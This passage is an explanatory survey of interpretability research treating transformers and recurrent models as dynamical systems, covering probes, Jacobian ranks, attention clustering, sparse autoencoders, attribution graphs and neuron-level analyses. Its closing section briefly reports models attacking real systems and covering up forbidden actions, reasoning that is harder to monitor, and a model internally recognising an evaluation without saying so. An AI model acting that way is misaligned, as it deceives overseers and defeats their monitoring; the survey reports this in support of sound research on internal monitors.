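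Blayney and colleagues used probes and the logit lens on multiple-choice science questions. Within each repetition, the probes generally worked best in the middle layers, and the logit lens became more accurate towards the end, as in ordinary transformers. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose for about ten repetitions and then levelled off. Attention patterns also recurred from one repetition to the next, so a description of what a layer does in one repetition often applies to later ones. In the smaller Ouro model, it no longer applied once the loop ran for many more repetitions than in training.

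The logit lens has an advantage in looped models. In an ordinary transformer, it applies the output layer to intermediate states, which that layer never received in training. In a looped model, every repetition ends at the same place in the network, so Olszowiec and colleagues could read the state after each one through the model's own output path.

Other results are less encouraging. According to their review, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that readings from Huginn oscillated, varied with the layer of the block they came from, and showed no clear chain of reasoning. Wang and Reid (2026) tried a Jacobian-based lens, which broke down at the boundary between repetitions in Ouro and held for only about two repetitions in Huginn.

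These tests all concern looped transformers, but some tools will probably transfer to Mamba layers too. A Mamba block adds its output to the same running total of activations that attention layers add to, so researchers can apply probes, the logit lens and feature dictionaries to that total as usual. Attention maps have no direct equivalent, but the products of decay factors show how strongly each earlier token still contributes to the state.

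The recurrent state is harder to analyze. A fact stored there may affect nothing until a question hundreds of tokens later depends on it. Until then, the fact need not appear in the running total at all, just as the third switch in the earlier example did not appear in the plot of the other two.

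## Transformers: which obstacles return and what interpretability does instead

An ordinary transformer has no recurrent state, so it isn't obvious what its phase portrait would show. Researchers treat it as a dynamical system either by counting each layer as a time step and following the model's internal activity through the layers, or by counting each generated token as a time step and following the text.

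### Layers as time steps

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it:

h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream when it reaches layer ℓ, and f_ℓ is what that layer computes. The equation resembles the rule for a network that updates in discrete steps, except that every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. The run also ends after the last layer (the 32nd in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), so there is no long-run behavior for limit sets to describe. Looped transformers have fixed points because they repeat the same block.

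A short run can still have structure. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. They took readings before the attention and feedforward steps of each layer, giving 64 readings per passage, each with 4,096 numbers. Most of the numbers changed gradually. Across passages, a number's value at one reading correlated strongly with its value at the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

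They also plotted each number against its own rate of change. The paths turned through an average of 10.74 full circles, which Fernando and Guitchounts compared to unstable cycles. This is weak evidence of cycles, because almost any fluctuating quantity will circle on such a plot. Its point moves right when it is above the horizontal axis, where the rate of change is positive, and left when it is below. A random walk with 64 positions and normally distributed steps turns through about 11 circles on average, if the rate of change at each position is the mean of the steps before and after it. In the control, which shuffled the order of the readings, the average was about zero. That suggests they shuffled the points after calculating the rates, which would remove the circling from a random walk too.

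In a more informative experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state to points on a ten-by-ten grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then let the remaining layers run. After a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards its usual path. After a move at the very start, it often ended up far away, and a move at layer 31 left almost no layers for it to recover. They call this behaviour "attractor-like", which is fair if it isn't read as a claim about the long run. They used only one short prompt, and each move also erased everything in the state outside that plane.

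### How many directions survive

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, then computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three models. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a small disturbance at the first layer on the output of the last. They summarised the product by its effective rank, a measure related to the participation ratio. The effective rank is 1 if the product passes on only one direction, and equals the full width of the residual stream if it passes on every direction equally.

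| Model | Layers | Effective rank, first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 32 | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, before training | 32 | about 326 |

Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, so the narrowing builds up over many layers. The untrained OLMo model is a good control because it differs from the trained one only in its weights. Most of the narrowing must therefore come from training.

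The effective rank is low because of terms that don't affect the eigenvalues. Suppose a layer replaces (x, y) with (0.9x + 5y, 0.9y). A disturbance to y grows more than fivefold in one step, nearly all of it in the x direction, even though both eigenvalues are 0.9, which would suggest that every disturbance shrinks. The 5y term also lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.01. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed terms of this kind from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

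They also stress that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which means disturbances rotate. But a matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% are complex.

An effective rank of seven is encouraging if you want a small description of Llama, but it doesn't make Llama a seven-dimensional system, because the seven directions can differ from one prompt to the next. The measure also gives little weight to directions with small effects, even though a small effect can decide between two nearly tied answers. These Jacobians also track only the effects of changing one token's numbers, whereas most of the model's information about a prompt reaches the last token from other tokens, through attention.

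*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also finds that the state's motion through the layers does not fully determine the computation. It uses both this motion and the state's location at selected depths as evidence.

### Tokens that drift together

Mathematicians have proved more about transformers by simplifying them. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat each token as a particle that moves according to

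dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The weight Pᵢⱼ is how much token i attends to token j, and the matrix V determines what the tokens pass on. The model treats the layers as continuous time, uses the same weights in every layer, and has one attention head, no feedforward layers and no normalisation. These changes let the system run indefinitely, and over time the tokens gather into clusters.

Two tokens are enough to show how slow this can be. Keep both at length 1, let attention favour similar tokens with strength β, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

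dc/dt = 2(1 − c²)/(1 + e^(β(1 − c)))

The right-hand side is positive whenever c is between −1 and 1, so the tokens always end up together. Starting at right angles, they take 1.9 units of time to reach a cosine of 0.9 if β is 1, 17 units if β is 5, and about 1,130 if β is 10. If one layer counts as one unit, 32 layers are enough to reach 0.9 in the first two cases, but in the third the cosine would rise only to about 0.003.

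Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), map the conditions under which they can prove that all tokens merge into one cluster, and note that the rate can be as small as e^−β. Rigollet, in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), describes how the tokens stay in several clusters for a very long time before the clusters merge. This stage is probably the one that matters for a model with a few dozen layers. If all the tokens had merged, the model would make the same prediction at every position. The limit set is therefore a poor guide to what the model does, as it was for the networks that remembered an angle. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) studies the attention used in language models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

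These theorems explain a tendency in attention, but they don't describe any trained model, because a trained model's layers differ and include feedforward steps that the theory leaves out.

### Generated text as the state

If each generated token is a time step, the state is the whole text so far. The same model reads the text at every step, so the rule never changes, and the run has no fixed end. But the text keeps growing, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Even when it repeats one word, each repetition makes the text longer and so produces a new state. Most systems also choose tokens partly at random, so each state has several possible next states.

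One way around this is to have the model rewrite a text repeatedly, which keeps the length roughly constant. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, the US Senate's filibuster was described as a "safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9, which were almost identical, and as a "protection" in round 8.

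Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier, where a score of 1 means the two were always identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B only 0.60, meaning its text differed from the version two rounds back by about 40% on average. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so their comparison of every round with every other is better evidence. It showed that even rounds resembled other even rounds, and odd rounds resembled other odd ones.

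The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they switched among four models. They suggest it arises because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that the original is also a good paraphrase of its paraphrase. Four other reversible tasks scored 0.65 to 0.87, although the highest score was for translating back and forth, where the text returns to its original language every second round anyway.

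This applies dynamical analysis to models with tens of billions of parameters, and it needed no access to their weights. Like the echo index of Ceni and colleagues' 500-neuron network, "two alternating versions" briefly describes a system whose state space nobody could draw. It doesn't explain why a model alternates between those two versions rather than others.

### The four obstacles in a transformer

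Transformers have far more state dimensions than any evolved network. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 4,096,000 state variables per layer, and one of 100,000 tokens gives about 410 million. Enumerating the possible texts instead isn't feasible either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens.

A transformer's trajectory depends on its input throughout, whether the time steps are layers or generated tokens. If they are layers, the prompt sets every token's starting state, which determines all the later states. In a network with a single attractor, the effect of the starting state would fade, but here it persists because the run is too short and the starting state contains the question the model has to answer. For any one token, the other tokens also act as an input that changes at every layer. If the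 time steps are generated tokens, every word the user types becomes a permanent part of the state.

The growth of the bifurcation diagram matters less, because nobody who studies a finished model needs to know what all the other settings of its eight billion weights would do. An analyst may still want to vary one thing at a time. For example, researchers can add a direction v, called a steering vector, to the residual stream h with strength a, replacing h with h + av. Increasing a from zero and recording the answers gives something like a bifurcation diagram with one axis, but in a finite stack of smooth layers the output changes continuously with a, and no attractor appears or vanishes. The model's top choice of token can still flip at a particular strength, which is usually what people want to find. An analyst can vary prompts in the same way, except that words can't change by arbitrarily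 small amounts.

A transformer's state space, like that of a large recurrent network, has too many dimensions to draw. Plotting the residual stream on two principal components has all the problems it has for recurrent networks, and with only 64 steps in 4,096 dimensions, even a random walk would trace a smooth curve.

### Splitting the state into parts

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, faces the same difficulty. The volume of a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can understand a function of thousands of variables by inspecting it everywhere. In a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah argued that the solution is to break the network's activity into parts that people can understand independently of one another.

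The ten unconnected switches described earlier can be understood this way, one at a time, only because they don't influence one another. Olah's argument is therefore a good reason to look for independent parts in a trained network, but it doesn't guarantee that the network has them.

The individual numbers in the residual stream were not obvious candidates, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called features, usually many more than the stream has dimensions. It then approximates each state by adding up a few of them:

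h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error

For any one state, most of the dictionary coefficients are zero. In a successful dictionary, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. The nearest counterpart in dynamical analysis is choosing axes with principal component analysis, which also gives coordinates for the state without describing how it changes.

Leaving out the error term can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's real state at one layer with an approximation from the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through features at many layers requires many such replacements, which can degrade the predictions further. The missing part may not matter for a given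 question, but an analyst can't assume so, just as an analyst of the three-switch network couldn't assume that the unplotted switch was idle.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal experiments can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives, and Fernando and Guitchounts' untrained OLMo model shows why this is useful. Fernando and Guitchounts sorted the residual stream's numbers into communities that vary together, and these communities helped account for the Jacobians. The effect was strongest in the untrained model, so it can't be evidence of something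 learned.

### Linearising around one prompt

An attribution graph is meant to show how one feature leads to another on a single prompt, which a list of features doesn't do. The analyst runs the model, records which features are active and where attention goes, and holds both fixed. The remaining computation is nearly linear, so each feature's effect on each later one is a single number. The largest effects become the arrows of the graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

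This closely resembles linearising a recurrent network around a slow point, except that the analyst linearises around one run instead of one state. It has the same weakness, because the graph may not hold for other prompts. The graph can also be misleading for the prompt it was built from. Suppose an output equals a + b up to a maximum of 1, and both a and b are 1. A small change to either has no effect, so the linear graph has no arrow from a or b, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. Real models probably have backup routes like this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

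*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is impressive for models of that size, but the researchers chose the prompts, and even a successful graph covers only part of what the model does with its prompt.

Other methods average over many prompts. The Jacobian lens finds the typical effect of a state at one layer on the model's final output, and uses it to read off the concepts in that state. It averages Jacobians from many token positions, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the states at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines these Jacobians with weights that mostly discard the bad ones. The result is still one linear map per layer.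 A method closer to slow-point analysis would keep the maps separate and switch between them, as the Jacobian switching method does for recurrent networks.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal state in words instead of breaking it into a list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to write the description and a second copy to reconstruct the state from it. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

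*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have taught the company a lot, but that someone has to interpret their complex output. This is the problem of surveyability again. A natural language autoencoder instead describes a state in words, which are easy to take in, but training rewards the description only for allowing a good reconstruction of that state. This doesn't require every statement in the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. A description of one state also doesn't predict the next state.

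### Going back to neurons

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several groups now think this was largely a mistake. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's feedforward layers are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Because these neurons are already part of the model, the method needs no trained dictionary and avoids the reconstruction error that a dictionary introduces.

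Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest case for full mechanistic accounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks their outlook may be far better than he had feared. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. They report similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

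According to Cammarata, many apparently unrelated jobs developed from one original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also cautions that the percentages depend on how strictly you define a single job and how much weak activity you count.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) highlights the paper's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The writer considers the work well thought through, but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished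 designs.

Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by examining both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some neurons are involved in unrelated facts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the same word, "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer.

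In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. The neurons they chose steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These results make Olah's plan look more realistic, because a network's own parts may be readable. They don't yet remove the difficulty that made evolved networks so hard to analyse. Every neuron in a CTRNN is completely understood from the start, yet Fitzpatrick couldn't work out how five of them told circles from diamonds. Understanding 97% of a language model's neurons therefore doesn't mean understanding 97% of its behaviour. If an answer depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and each has an independent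 97% chance of being understood, the whole chain is understood only about 54% of the time. Even then, someone has to work out what the 20 neurons do together.

Language models are easier to analyze than the circle-catching agent in one respect. During a single pass, a signal can't return to a layer it has already left, so an analyst can follow it from input to output. Fitzpatrick could not do this among the agent's interneurons.

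Researchers can also make the connections easier to follow by training a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a neuron that could have read from 4,096 numbers reads from about four. To find the circuit for a task, they replace parts of the model with their average activity and keep the smallest set of parts that still does the task. Like the almost-linear network, the sparse transformer is a design chosen because people can analyse it. So far, the circuits found this way perform simple tasks, and they may differ from the circuits that do the same tasks in ordinary models. Such designs don't always reduce performance. In one comparison at equal computing power, replacing all of a transformer's feedforward layers with sparse, linear ones improved its predictions.

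### Anthropic changes its priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change of direction at the company that did much to develop feature dictionaries and attribution graphs. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studying models at other levels of detail.

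Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" during these incidents. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

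Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help advanced AI go well, and its use of experiments to measure progress.

Two leading teams giving up a goal is some evidence that it is hard, but not strong evidence that it is impossible, because a team that expected to succeed in ten years would also give it up if it needed results in one. Goodfire published its case for neurons only weeks before Lindsey's update, and others are taking it seriously. OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.
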